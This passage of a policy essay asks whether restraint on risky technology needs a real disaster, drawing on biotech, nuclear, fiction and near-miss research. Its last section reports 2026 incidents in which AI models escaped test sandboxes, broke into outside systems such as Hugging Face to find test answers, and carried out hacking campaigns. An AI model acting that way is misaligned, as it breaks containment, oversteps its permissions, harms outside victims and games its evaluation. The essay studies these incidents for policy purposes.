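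People learned from BSE that governments and food companies could be confidently wrong, and they applied that lesson to modified crops. BSE was not a defining catastrophe for those crops, because it provided no evidence about what they could do. A disaster from another field does therefore count as a memory, but what people remember is misplaced trust. That memory can start restraint quickly, but it doesn't help people identify which products deserve it. The moratorium covered crops for which scientists had found no evidence of harm to the people who ate them.

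Europe restricted a technology that had not caused a disaster, which counts against premise 3 of the pessimistic argument. The argument could survive in a weaker form, in which restraint requires some remembered disaster, whether or not the technology caused it. But people can nearly always connect some past disaster to a new danger, so this weaker argument would no longer give a reason to expect AI to be the exception.

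### What made restraint possible

| Research | Who could do it | Who could punish | Step to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | A fairly small number of laboratories | NIH, by withdrawing grants | The experiment itself | No known breach of the pause |
| Human cloning, 1997 | Animal-cloning experts working with fertility doctors | Funders, and courts in many countries | Starting a pregnancy | No proven breach |
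| Heritable editing, 2015 | Many laboratories, with a fertility clinic | Courts, employers, journals | Starting a pregnancy | Broken in 2018 |
| Mirror life, 2024 | Nobody yet | Mainly public funders | Building a mirror genome or cell | Untested |
| Modified crops in Europe, 1998 | A few large seed companies | Regulators and supermarkets | Approval for sale | Moratorium until 2004, little cultivation since |

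Scientists' norms were easiest to keep when few people could do the research and most of them knew one another. Berg's letter could reach nearly everyone who mattered, and its readers had the training to judge whether his worry was reasonable. They also needed grants and wanted to publish, so funders and journals could penalize anyone who defied the norm. CRISPR spread the relevant skill much more widely, and the norm against heritable editing is the only one of these norms that someone has broken.

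It helped that Berg and Adamala had something to lose by raising the alarm. Berg had postponed his own experiment and Adamala abandoned hers, so listeners had less reason to suspect them of exaggerating than they would a campaigner or a rival. Restraint didn't always require warnings from such researchers, though, since many plant scientists defended modified crops and Europeans restricted them anyway.

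Each norm also needs a step that people can identify and block. Placing an edited embryo in a womb is an obvious one. For mirror life, Fady thinks everyone could agree not to try to make an organism, but people disagree about whether to make a mirror ribosome, which would let scientists mass-produce mirror proteins. It would make useful drugs cheaper, but it would also bring scientists closer to making a mirror cell. NTI's *Risky Business* proposes that suppliers of specialised materials and enzyme-design software screen their customers, so that suppliers as well as funders could catch people who break the norm.

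### When companies have something to gain

Berg doubted that Asilomar could happen again in a commercial field. He wrote in 2008 that scientists at publicly funded institutions should settle the rules early with the public, because it would be too late once corporate scientists dominated the research. In 1974 most of the relevant biologists worked at universities. Within a few years Boyer helped to found Genentech, which used recombinant DNA to make human insulin, and firms stood to profit from looser guidelines. The guidelines loosened, but evidence of safety arrived at the same time, so we cannot tell from this case whether they would have stayed strict if the danger had been real and the profits just as large.

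Heritable editing is a better guide, but not an encouraging one, because a start-up with private money does not need an NIH grant or a paper in a famous journal, and it can look for a country with weaker rules. Mirror life has a similar gap in oversight. Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* finds that federal biosafety policy generally does not cover privately funded research, and the American government conceded in its July policy that closing the gap would take further legislation. John Glass, one of the scientists behind the mirror-life warning, said in Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* that he could imagine a drug company promising to keep a completely safe mirror organism contained.

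Commercial interests can also support a norm. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, which represents companies developing gene and cell therapies for existing patients, supports the moratorium on heritable editing. If heritable editing harmed a baby, it could ruin the reputation of the treatments those companies sell. European supermarkets stopped using genetically modified ingredients because they feared losing customers. Firms defend restraint when it protects their main business and oppose it when the forbidden product is what they mainly sell.

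AI companies are mostly in the second position. Many of the people best able to judge the danger work for them. Some of these employees have called for a slowdown, but they have nothing like NIH's power over grants, and a researcher who refuses to build a system can expect a colleague to do it.

### Technologies that societies declined to pursue

Jeffrey Heninger, who has compiled cases of abandoned technologies, argues that stopping a powerful technology would be fairly ordinary and would not require a disaster or a global police state. His main example is American nuclear power. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission expected reactors to supply more than half of the country's electricity by 2000. Regulators kept adding requirements until new plants were too expensive to build, and reactors have supplied about a fifth of it since the late 1980s, while the rest of the economy continued to grow.

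According to Heninger, the research also did not simply move abroad. Innovation tends to happen in a few places with the right mix of skilled people, capital and law, and countries that ignore international norms seldom have it. He therefore thinks it is easier to prevent a technology from being invented than to stop it from spreading afterwards. With AI, governments would also have only a few chip makers and a few leading developers to watch.

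Critics objected that Heninger had collected successes and left out bans that failed, especially bans on things that people can make cheaply and in secret. His cases refute the claim that nobody can ever stop a profitable technology, but a list of successes cannot show how often people manage to stop one. He accepts that most technologies meet no such resistance, and that the bans that worked took a concerted effort.

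Another objection is that AI brings in money sooner than nuclear power does. A nuclear plant takes many years to build and longer to repay its cost, so every new requirement raises a cost that investors already dislike. A company can train an AI system and begin selling it within a year. Electricity companies could also use coal or gas instead of uranium without their customers noticing, but a company that gave up its most capable AI would have to persuade customers to accept a worse product, or hope that its rivals had given up theirs.

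Nuclear power is also a poor example of restraint without a remembered catastrophe, since some of the dread of reactors probably came from Hiroshima. Recombinant DNA and mirror life are stronger evidence against premise 3, because in both cases an argument persuaded specialists to stop work that excited them. But these specialists belonged to a small profession, had other experiments to do, and mostly didn't work for companies with shareholders.

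## Whether fiction can stand in for a disaster

Some scientists gave up their work on mirror cells after closely studying a disaster the cells might cause. Most voters and politicians will never study AI that closely, but nearly all of them have seen a film in which machines turn on people. Under Premise 4, imagined disasters cannot substitute for a real one. Psychologists have tested whether imagining an event makes it seem more likely, and researchers have measured the effects of a few films.

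### What imagining an event does

Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the coming American presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than did those who imagined Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a champion college football team having a good season or a bad one. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but did not change their predictions of the team's record. In both experiments, some students also had to explain the outcome they had imagined, which made no further difference.

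Imagination can affect behaviour too. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012; first published 1985) describes an earlier study of homeowners deciding whether to buy cable television. About 47 per cent of those who had imagined enjoying it later subscribed, compared with about 20 per cent of those who had only received information about it.

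Sherman's own experiment tested what happens when an event is hard to imagine. The researchers told students about a disease spreading on campus. In one version it caused low energy, muscle aches and severe headaches. In the other it caused a vague sense of disorientation, a malfunctioning nervous system and an inflamed liver. Some students only read the description, while others also tried to imagine having the disease. Imagining the aches and headaches made students think they were more likely to catch it, but trying to imagine the inflamed liver made them think they were less likely to, apparently because they took the difficulty of imagining it as a sign that it would not happen.

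That second result is a problem for anyone warning about misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such a system might behave well in every test and gain influence slowly, so there is little to picture. A person who tries to imagine it and fails may end up less worried than if nobody had asked her to. Robots with guns are much easier to imagine, but they are a different danger. Both experiments are old and small, and they rely on the same idea of mental ease as the assertiveness study, which has replicated poorly.

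Imagination may also add little when people already picture a danger clearly. *A Terrible Future*, a study of how people judge the risk of terrorism, found that imagining a future attack did not make the risk seem greater. One explanation discussed in the paper is that news coverage had already made such attacks vivid. If so, stories should have the most effect when they depict dangers that people can imagine but have seldom imagined.

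A much larger pair of experiments supports this. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used AI to help Americans write stories about their own lives after something had gone wrong. In the first experiment, with 1,007 people, the stories were about waiting 14 months for an appointment because of cuts to the training of medical specialists. In the second, with 894, they were about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted daily life. One comparison group read a ready-made story on the same subject, and another used the same system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

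The table shows how much closer the personal stories made the risk feel, and how much they raised support for policies to deal with it. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. A rise of 0.38 standard deviations would put a typical person above about 65 per cent of the comparison group.

| Personal story compared with | Medical training: closeness | Medical training: policy support | Satellites: closeness | Satellites: policy support |
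|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made story | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.90 | 0.67 |

Subtracting the first row from the second gives a rough estimate of the effect of the ready-made stories alone. They made the risks feel closer by about half a standard deviation, but changed policy support by only −0.06 in one experiment and 0.13 in the other. A film is also a ready-made story, so these results are discouraging for anyone who hopes a good film will create a norm.

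The personal stories did better, especially among people who knew little about the subject. Ashkinaze and colleagues expected policy views to move more on satellites because that issue divides Americans less than science funding does. Neither experiment was about AI risk, but they show that a danger can start to feel close to people without much change in their opinions about what to do.

### Films and their audiences

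On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film in which a nuclear war destroys Kansas City and leaves people in nearby Lawrence, Kansas, dying of radiation sickness. Few works of fiction have had a better chance to change public opinion. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how to warn the public about AI, cites a study by Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak as evidence that the film raised concern and mobilised people.

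William Adams and colleagues at George Washington University, however, polled Americans by telephone just before and just after the broadcast and found hardly any change in their views on defence policy. People had been arguing about a nuclear freeze for two years, so many had presumably made up their minds. The government also replied immediately, with George Shultz, the secretary of state, appearing on the same channel right after the film to argue that the administration's policies were the way to prevent such a war. Viewers who agreed that nuclear war would be horrible could still disagree about whether to build more missiles.

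Trippenbach and colleagues add that viewers of *The Day After* already had some basis for imagining nuclear war. They had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and millions of people could remember bombed cities from the Second World War. So even the success they credit to the film is weak evidence that fiction can replace a catastrophe, because the film may have worked by reviving the memory of one, which no film about AI can do.

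Climate change is a closer match, since in 2004 few people had a particular climate disaster to remember. The film *The Day After Tomorrow*, released that May, showed a sudden shift in ocean currents freezing New York. A few weeks later, Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed 529 American adults, 139 of whom had seen it. Those viewers were more worried about global warming than the other respondents and thought several of its possible effects more likely. But people who were already worried may have been more likely to see the film, and statistical adjustments can only partly correct for that. Leiserowitz also estimated that only about a tenth of American adults saw the film in cinemas, and he found no sign that it had changed national opinion.

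In a British study of the same film, Thomas Lowe and colleagues questioned cinemagoers before and after they watched it. The film left them more anxious about climate change and about unrelated problems such as radioactive waste, but they now thought climate change was *less* likely to cause extreme events. Viewers had trouble telling which parts were science, and some seem to have become more sceptical about climate change altogether. A film can therefore increase people's fear of a danger while weakening their belief that it is real, which is a poor basis for a norm.

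### Films and the people in charge

A film might lead to restraint by influencing a few powerful viewers, as well as through public opinion. Ronald Reagan watched *The Day After* at Camp David in October 1983, six weeks before the broadcast, and wrote in his diary that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". In December 1987 he signed a treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev that eliminated a whole class of nuclear missiles.

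Reagan's diary gives limited support for linking *The Day After* to the treaty. He went on to write that America had to do everything it could "to have a deterrent" and to prevent a nuclear war, which was already his policy. New American missiles arrived in West Germany three days after the broadcast. He had also disliked nuclear weapons for years, and that autumn he attended a military briefing on America's real war plans, which he later compared to the film. The film may have strengthened his feelings, but the treaty came four years later, when the Soviet Union had a new leader.

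The case is stronger for *WarGames*, a film released in June 1983 about a teenager who breaks into a military computer while looking for games and nearly starts a nuclear war. Reagan watched it the weekend it came out. The journalist Fred Kaplan recounts in *Dark Territory* (2016) that a few days later Reagan described the plot to a meeting of officials and members of Congress, then asked John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. A week later Vessey told him that the problem was much worse than he thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive, NSDD-145, on the security of government computers.

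In this case, one viewer's question eventually led to a decision. But he got a useful answer only because some experts had worried about the problem since the 1960s. One of them, Willis Ware of RAND, had advised the film's writers. The film drew attention to an existing concern, much as a disaster can when a proposal is ready.

The officials also chose to address a secondary danger in the film, that an outsider could break into a computer as the teenager does. *WarGames* mainly warns against handing nuclear decisions to a computer that cannot tell a game from a war, but officials could find the film useful without accepting that argument. Their directive gave the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, so much authority over civilian computers that Congress transferred much of it to a civilian agency in 1987.

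### Killer robots and AI scenarios

Fiction about dangerous machines is so common that it often gives people their first idea of AI. *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science Fiction in HCI Literature* (2018), a review of research on how people use computers, quotes a study in which most participants responded to the term AI by describing science-fiction films they had seen. Paul Scharre, an American expert on autonomous weapons, has written that he is struck by how much the *Terminator* films influence debate about these weapons. ICDS (2018), an Estonian defence institute, quotes him wondering whether people would fear them without the films.

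Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young tested this with a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, and summarised the results for Good Authority, a political science website. They asked people which popular science-fiction films and series they had seen, and whether they opposed autonomous weapons. Half answered the questions about films first, which would have brought killer robots to mind. The researchers also used the term "killer robots" with only some respondents.

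Neither the label nor the order of the questions had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a great deal of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and more so if they had answered the film questions first. The link between viewing and opposition may exist only because people who dislike such weapons enjoy such films. The extra effect of question order among heavy viewers is more convincing because the researchers randomized the order. When people explained their opposition in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical reasons.

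We can learn little from this experiment about what would have happened if nobody had made *The Terminator*. Nearly everyone in the sample had grown up with the idea of killer robots, so reminding them of it could not have much effect.

In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on catastrophic risks, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell released *Slaughterbots*, a film of about eight minutes. It depicts cheap, palm-sized drones that recognise faces and kill by firing an explosive into the victim's skull. Campaigners showed it to diplomats at the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. Millions of people have watched it online, but nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether it changed their views. The diplomats took another nine years to agree to draft a text, so any effect on governments was slow.

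*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors, is the best-known written scenario. Published in April 2025, it tells a month-by-month story in which companies use AI to speed up AI research until their systems escape human control. In one ending humanity dies out, and in another it slows AI development in time. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it. But when Douthat asked about a pause, Vance worried that China would not pause as well, which suggests that a reader can take a scenario seriously and come away more anxious to win the race.

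Trippenbach and colleagues doubt that *AI 2027* will do much to move the public. They think its later stages feel unrealistic because the scenario depends on exponential growth, which people consistently underestimate. When they tested messages about AI on 1,063 people, those about extinction performed worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children did best. Public searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through several famous warnings and rose only in August 2025, after press reports linking young people's suicides to chatbots. These researchers work for organisations that run or advise campaigns, and a search is only a sign of curiosity. Still, reports of a small number of real deaths seem to have prompted searches when warnings of human extinction had not.

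Non-fiction warnings about AI have measurably changed people's views. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans articles on the catastrophic risks of AI. Afterwards, the readers had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make it safe. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they worried more about humans losing control, perhaps partly because the questions asked before and after were different. One article compared the power of AI to that of nuclear weapons, so even this warning relied partly on the memory of Hiroshima.

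*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard before and after Soares spoke about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The 15 who knew only a little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. The people who chose to attend were plainly worried already, and some may have wanted to please Soares, who was both the speaker and one of the researchers. Neither study shows how long the change lasted, and even people who have seen a real disaster lose interest, as they do with flood insurance.

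Overall, the evidence favours the first half of premise 4, though less strongly than pessimists suggest. Fiction can make a danger feel closer, and it occasionally reaches a leader who asks the right question, but nobody has shown that a story by itself created a lasting norm.

### Objections to relying on fiction

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the book with Soares, believes AI could kill everyone, but he has argued since 2007 that fiction is a bad way to think about it. He calls the mistake generalising from fictional evidence. A novelist chooses each event because it makes a better story, so the events are not evidence of what will happen. Yet once somebody mentions *The Terminator*, people tend to ask how the future will differ from the film, though they have no reason to start there.

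A story is not evidence, but readers can easily mistake a detailed scenario by knowledgeable people for it. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all ten happening is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 per cent. Every added detail makes the story easier to picture but lowers the chance that it will come true as written. That low figure applies only to that story. The same disaster might happen in many other ways, so finding a mistake in step six doesn't show that the danger is small.

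People also remember false details from fiction as fact, though a specific warning can help. Andrew Butler and colleagues (2009) had students read accurate texts about history and watch clips from popular films about the same events. When the two disagreed, students often recalled the film's version as true. A general warning that films contain errors did little good, but telling students exactly which detail was wrong largely prevented the mistake. The writer of an AI scenario could likewise mark which steps rest on evidence and which are invented.

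A story that proves nothing can still legitimately show people one way that an event they had thought impossible could happen, which should lead them to examine the argument. A film can also give two people a quick way to refer to the same idea without either treating it as a prediction.

A more serious difficulty is that a popular story can fix the wrong picture of the danger. The Terminator has a visible body and hates people, or at least hunts them. A misaligned system might have no body, bear no ill will and be popular with its users. A norm based on the film might forbid armed robots but allow someone to train a far more dangerous system in a data centre. *Slaughterbots* was made to give viewers a more accurate picture, at least of weapons, but nobody has tested whether it displaces the old one. Somewhat reassuringly, most of Young and Carpenter's respondents could explain their opposition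 without mentioning a film.

If Sherman's result holds for AI, a faithful story about misalignment could persuade fewer people than *The Terminator* because it would be harder to imagine. Personal stories of the kind Ashkinaze and colleagues tested might help, because people can picture their own hospital or bank going wrong. But these stories don't make the AI system behind the failure any easier to picture.

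Opponents can also use fiction to dismiss a risk. An article in The Wire Science called the danger from AI systems low, "be they Skynet or Lemony Snicket", after the computer network in the *Terminator* films and a writer of children's books. It also argued that there was no obvious path from systems that predict the next word to one that could form a hostile intent or escape control. Readers can weigh that argument against later evidence, but the joke about Skynet may persuade people who never read that far. The British study of *The Day After Tomorrow* suggests that fiction may lead people to dismiss a risk even when nobody is mocking the idea.

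Avoiding references to fiction might not help much, though. Many governments regarded blinding lasers as science fiction before manufacturers advertised them, and anyone who warns about a technology that does not exist yet will hear the same comparison, even if they never mention fiction.

Some critics also worry that frightening stories about the future distract people from the harm AI does now. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports experiments with 10,800 people that tested this. Doomsday narratives made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about problems such as bias and misinformation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these experiments answer the question only for individuals. A government with one small AI office could still assign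 its staff to the wrong problem.

### When a real event follows

*The China Syndrome* opened in American cinemas on 16 March 1979. In the film, operators at a nuclear plant misread the water level because of a faulty gauge and nearly uncover the reactor's core, and the company hides evidence of bad welding. People in the nuclear industry called the film absurd. Twelve days after it opened, operators at Three Mile Island misjudged how much water was in their reactor and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

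The film had not produced any new rules in those twelve days, and it might have had little effect without the accident. But it gave people a way to understand confusing news. Viewers had just seen what a meltdown was and had seen a company lie about one, so they had an alternative to the industry's reassuring account of the accident. Nobody can separate the film's effect from the accident's, since both reached the public in the same fortnight. The film is still a plausible reason why an accident that did no measurable harm to anyone seemed so frightening.

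*WarGames* had a similar but smaller effect. In August 1983 the press reported that the FBI had identified a group of young people from Milwaukee who had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. They had done little damage, and the story might have seemed a curiosity before the film came out that June. Journalists immediately compared them to the boy in the film. The following year a congressional committee cited *WarGames* in its report on a bill against computer crime.

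In both cases the story resembled the event closely enough for people to connect them. Recognizing a danger is different from worrying about it, and an inaccurate picture of the danger does more harm to recognition. Someone who expects a robot with red eyes may mistake an AI system copying itself to another company's computers for a software fault, and ask only when the engineers will fix it.

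## Near misses, and what followed the AI incidents of 2026

Unlike a film, a near miss really happened, but according to premise 4 it still cannot create a norm the way a disaster can. Psychology gives this view some support, because people who escape harm by luck often conclude that they were never in much danger.

### Taking comfort from luck

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to judge the manager of a space mission. In one version the mission succeeded, in another it failed, and in a third it ran into trouble but survived by chance. Participants rated the manager of the near miss about as highly as the manager of the successful mission, and rated both above the manager of the failed one.

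In a second set of studies, Dillon and Tinsley had students operate a simulated Mars rover, with payoffs that depended on their choices. All the students received information about possible damage to the rover's wheels, but only some also received a paragraph describing a near miss. Those who read about the near miss made riskier choices. The same probability of failure felt less dangerous to them than to the others, though they did not necessarily think failure was less likely.

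Some reassurance from a near miss can be reasonable. Suppose an AI company doesn't know how often its systems will escape from a test, or how often an escape will end in disaster. It thinks each rate is equally likely to be 10 per cent or 50 per cent, independently of the other. Each rate averages 30 per cent, so the chance that the next test ends in disaster is 30 per cent of 30 per cent, or 9 per cent. If a system then escapes and does no harm, the company learns that escapes are probably more common than it thought, but also less likely to end in disaster. Together these changes raise the chance of disaster in the next test to about 10.5 per cent. If the next two tests also end in harmless escapes, that chance falls to about 7.9 per cent.

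In this example, the first near miss should worry the company slightly, and only a run of them should reassure it. But a company that already knew how often its systems escape would learn only that this escape ended without disaster. So a near miss is most alarming, and rightly so, when it reveals a kind of failure that people had thought rare or impossible.

Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) argue in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* that householders also mistake luck for resilience. People who had come through earlier storms unharmed did less to protect themselves from the next one. OHS Online notes in *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) that this was true of professional risk experts as well as the general public.

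The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) reports that people take more risk after a near miss they see as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions after one they see as a disaster that almost happened. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls these resilient and vulnerable near misses. A house that a hurricane leaves standing could be either, depending on whether its owner thinks about the sound roof or about the tree that nearly fell on the house. In another hurricane experiment, Dillon and Tinsley found that a harmless near miss made people less willing to protect themselves, but a near miss with some obvious harm did not.

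Most of these studies used imaginary storms, and some evidence suggests that people behave more sensibly in real ones. In 1996 many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Hurricane Fran threatened the same coast soon afterwards. Dillon cites a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, who tested whether people ignored the second warning because the first had been a false alarm. They found that the false alarm had little influence on what people decided the second time.

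Leaders can also influence how people interpret a near miss. Peter Madsen studied NASA's record and found that the agency recognised near misses better when its managers emphasised safety and the importance of the project, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*. For a near miss to support a norm against dangerous AI, therefore, somebody has to explain how close it came to disaster, and people have to trust that person.

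### Cuba and the false alarms

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the best example of a near miss that changed policy. The Soviet Union had secretly put nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President Kennedy announced on television that the US Navy would stop further shipments. For six days people waited to see whether there would be a war. On the worst day, 27 October, Soviet forces shot down an American spy plane over the island and killed its pilot. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, reached a settlement the next day.

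During the crisis, messages between the two leaders had taken hours to arrive. In June 1963 their governments agreed to set up the "hotline", a direct line between Washington and Moscow. That August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Hardly anyone regarded the crisis as proof that deterrence was safe, so it was a vulnerable near miss in Dillon's sense.

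The crisis was only one cause of the test ban. Diplomats had been negotiating a ban since 1958, and millions of people already wanted one because of fallout. The two leaders therefore had a proposal ready when they became frightened enough to compromise. Neither agreement limited the number of weapons, and the Soviet Union went on to build far more missiles, partly so that it would never have to back down again.

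The false alarm of 26 September 1983 led to nothing of the kind. A Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would involve many more missiles and told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. It had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for launches. Petrov's decision may not have been all that prevented a nuclear war, since his superiors could also have waited for radar to confirm the attack. The Soviet government kept the incident secret and the public learned of it only in the 1990s, so campaigners could not use it and foreign governments could not respond to it at the time.

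Publicity would not necessarily have been enough to create a norm. In November 1979 American warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack because somebody had fed them a training exercise, and in June 1980 a faulty chip produced more false warnings. Newspapers reported these alarms and senators investigated them. The senators concluded that the country had never been close to launching its missiles by mistake. They treated the alarms as evidence that the safeguards worked, which was defensible because officers had checked other sensors and found no attack. The air force improved its equipment and procedures, but no new norm followed.

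### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets that other developers share, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into some of its internal computers. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials used by its services. The company found no sign that the intruder had tampered with the models it offers the public. It reported the break-in to the police without knowing whose AI was responsible.

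OpenAI admitted on 21 July that the AI was its own. It had been testing the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test, though nobody had told them to. In *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), a commentary from the Washington research institute CNAS, Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan infer that OpenAI did not know what its models had done until Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in.

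Anthropic then searched its own records and disclosed three cases in which its models had entered outside systems during tests. It later disclosed a fourth. Meta disclosed a case on 6 August, and Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had done something similar.

Kahn and Forlini (2026) recall in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* that some experts had long said governments would act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI". The comparison fits better than they may have intended, because people accepted most of the facts and drew opposite conclusions, as they had after Three Mile Island. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, took the break-in as evidence that nobody yet knows how to build such systems safely. Hugging Face's own chief executive, Clément Delangue, thanked OpenAI's team and called it "quite mind-blowing" that the models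 had managed it alone. The security specialist Dan Guido called it a containment failure "with the safeties turned off", which suggests that the safeties would otherwise have worked.

### Why earlier incidents drew less notice

Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay published that August, argues that little about the break-in was new. The table compares it with earlier cases the essay describes:

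| Incident | Who directed the AI | Who was affected | Who told the public | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state hacking campaign, disclosed November 2025 | Hackers, with AI doing 80–90% of the work | Several organisations | Anthropic, in a special report | Front-page news and one hearing in Congress |
| Attack on Mexican government, December 2025 to February 2026 | A criminal, with AI doing about 75% | Nine agencies, and people named in hundreds of millions of records | Small security firms | Very little |
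| Escape of Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Nobody | No known victim | Anthropic, deep in a 244-page document | Very little |
| JadePuffer extortion attack, July 2026 | Unknown attackers, with AI doing all of it | Target of the extortion | A security firm | Almost none |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Nobody | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Bills, official letters and a Senate investigation |

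The essay says the difference arose partly because the break-in made a good story. Anybody can follow a story about a machine that escaped from its laboratory and robbed a neighbour, whereas specialists often try to persuade politicians with graphs of how fast AI is improving. This explanation is plausible and fits the experiments on imagination, but the April escape had much the same plot and hardly anyone noticed it.

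The essay puts more weight on who publicised the incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic announced the summer's incidents prominently and stressed their importance. Nobody with comparable authority had done this for the Mexican attack, although it did by far the most harm of any case in the table. The Chinese campaign is a problem for this explanation, because Anthropic publicised it heavily but Congress lost interest within weeks.

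Another possible reason is that the break-in had a victim people could name. The Mexican attack also had victims, including people whose reports of domestic violence were among the stolen records, but they were anonymous and numbered in the millions. Hugging Face was a single company, well known in the industry, and its chief executive talked to reporters. Having a victim outside OpenAI also made the incident harder to hide. CNAS quotes Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, who argues that companies face more pressure to disclose incidents that harm outsiders than those that stay inside their own systems. If OpenAI's models had spent the weekend breaking into other parts of OpenAI, the public might not have found out, just as Soviet citizens did not find out about Petrov's false alarm.

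The table suggests another difference, which is that the break-in at Hugging Face was the first of these cases with an outside victim and no human attacker. In most of the earlier cases, people could blame hackers and treat the AI as a tool the hackers had misused. In April nobody directed the AI, but nobody outside Anthropic was known to have suffered. With only five cases, we can only guess whether this difference mattered, and the break-in differed in other ways too. For example, OpenAI's models found a previously unknown software flaw, which made their attack technically more serious than those Anthropic reported in July.

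The earlier incidents may also have mattered more than the lack of headlines suggests. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher whom Kahn and Forlini interviewed, doubted that the break-in alone would lead to regulation. He thought it would have more effect because Mythos's skill at finding software flaws had already alarmed American officials in April.

### Whether the alarm was hype

The companies' authority also makes some people suspicious. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, a Lawfare article, argues that OpenAI presented its carelessness as evidence of how powerful its models were. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it invited its victim to join a programme for using the same models in defence. Klonick thinks OpenAI described a failure of control in the most flattering terms available, not that it staged the incident. The historian Lee Vinsel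 calls this kind of thing "criti-hype", criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims and so helps to advertise its products.

Klonick worries most about the law that might result. If people believe the models escaped because they were too powerful, they will want a way to shut powerful models down. In her view, the incident showed more ordinary failures: a company had relaxed its safeguards for a test, built a poor enclosure and exposed a stranger to harm, and no law had required it to tell anybody beforehand or made clear who would pay. She would prefer compulsory incident reports, independent audits of containment, liability rules, and security standards for such tests. She adds that a bad rule is hard to remove once companies have organised themselves around it, as with cookie notices.

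She is probably right that a shutdown switch would not have prevented this attack. If OpenAI did not know that its models were inside Hugging Face's computers, it had no reason to switch them off. But bad containment explains only how the models reached the internet, not why they then broke into another company. An employee would not normally do that just because somebody forgot to lock them in. Anthropic's later review of its own cases found both kinds of failure. A misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, and the models had then discounted evidence that the systems they were attacking were real.

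The alarm also led lawmakers to propose measures other than the kill switch that Klonick dislikes. The kill-switch bill she criticises would also require incident reports, and two days after OpenAI's announcement, members of Congress introduced a separate bill that includes independent audits. Lawmakers can support most of the measures on her list whether they think the models are dangerous or the companies are sloppy, which may make those measures easier to pass than a ban.

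### What Congress did

Several of the proposals that people now associate with the break-in are older than it is. The table shows the main steps in 2026:

| Date | Step | Was it under way before the break-in became public? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Draft of the Great American AI Act | Yes |
| 25 June | AI Incident Reporting Act | Yes |
| 23 July | FRONTIER Act | Yes, its sponsors took it from the June draft |
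| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act | Unclear, though the break-in prompted its launch |
| 3 August | Letters to OpenAI from a House subcommittee and 15 state attorneys general | No |
| 24 August | Proposal to add containment rules to the FRONTIER Act | No |
| 10 September | Senate investigation of OpenAI | No |
| 19 November | House caucus on AI safety | Unclear, but its founders cited the break-in |

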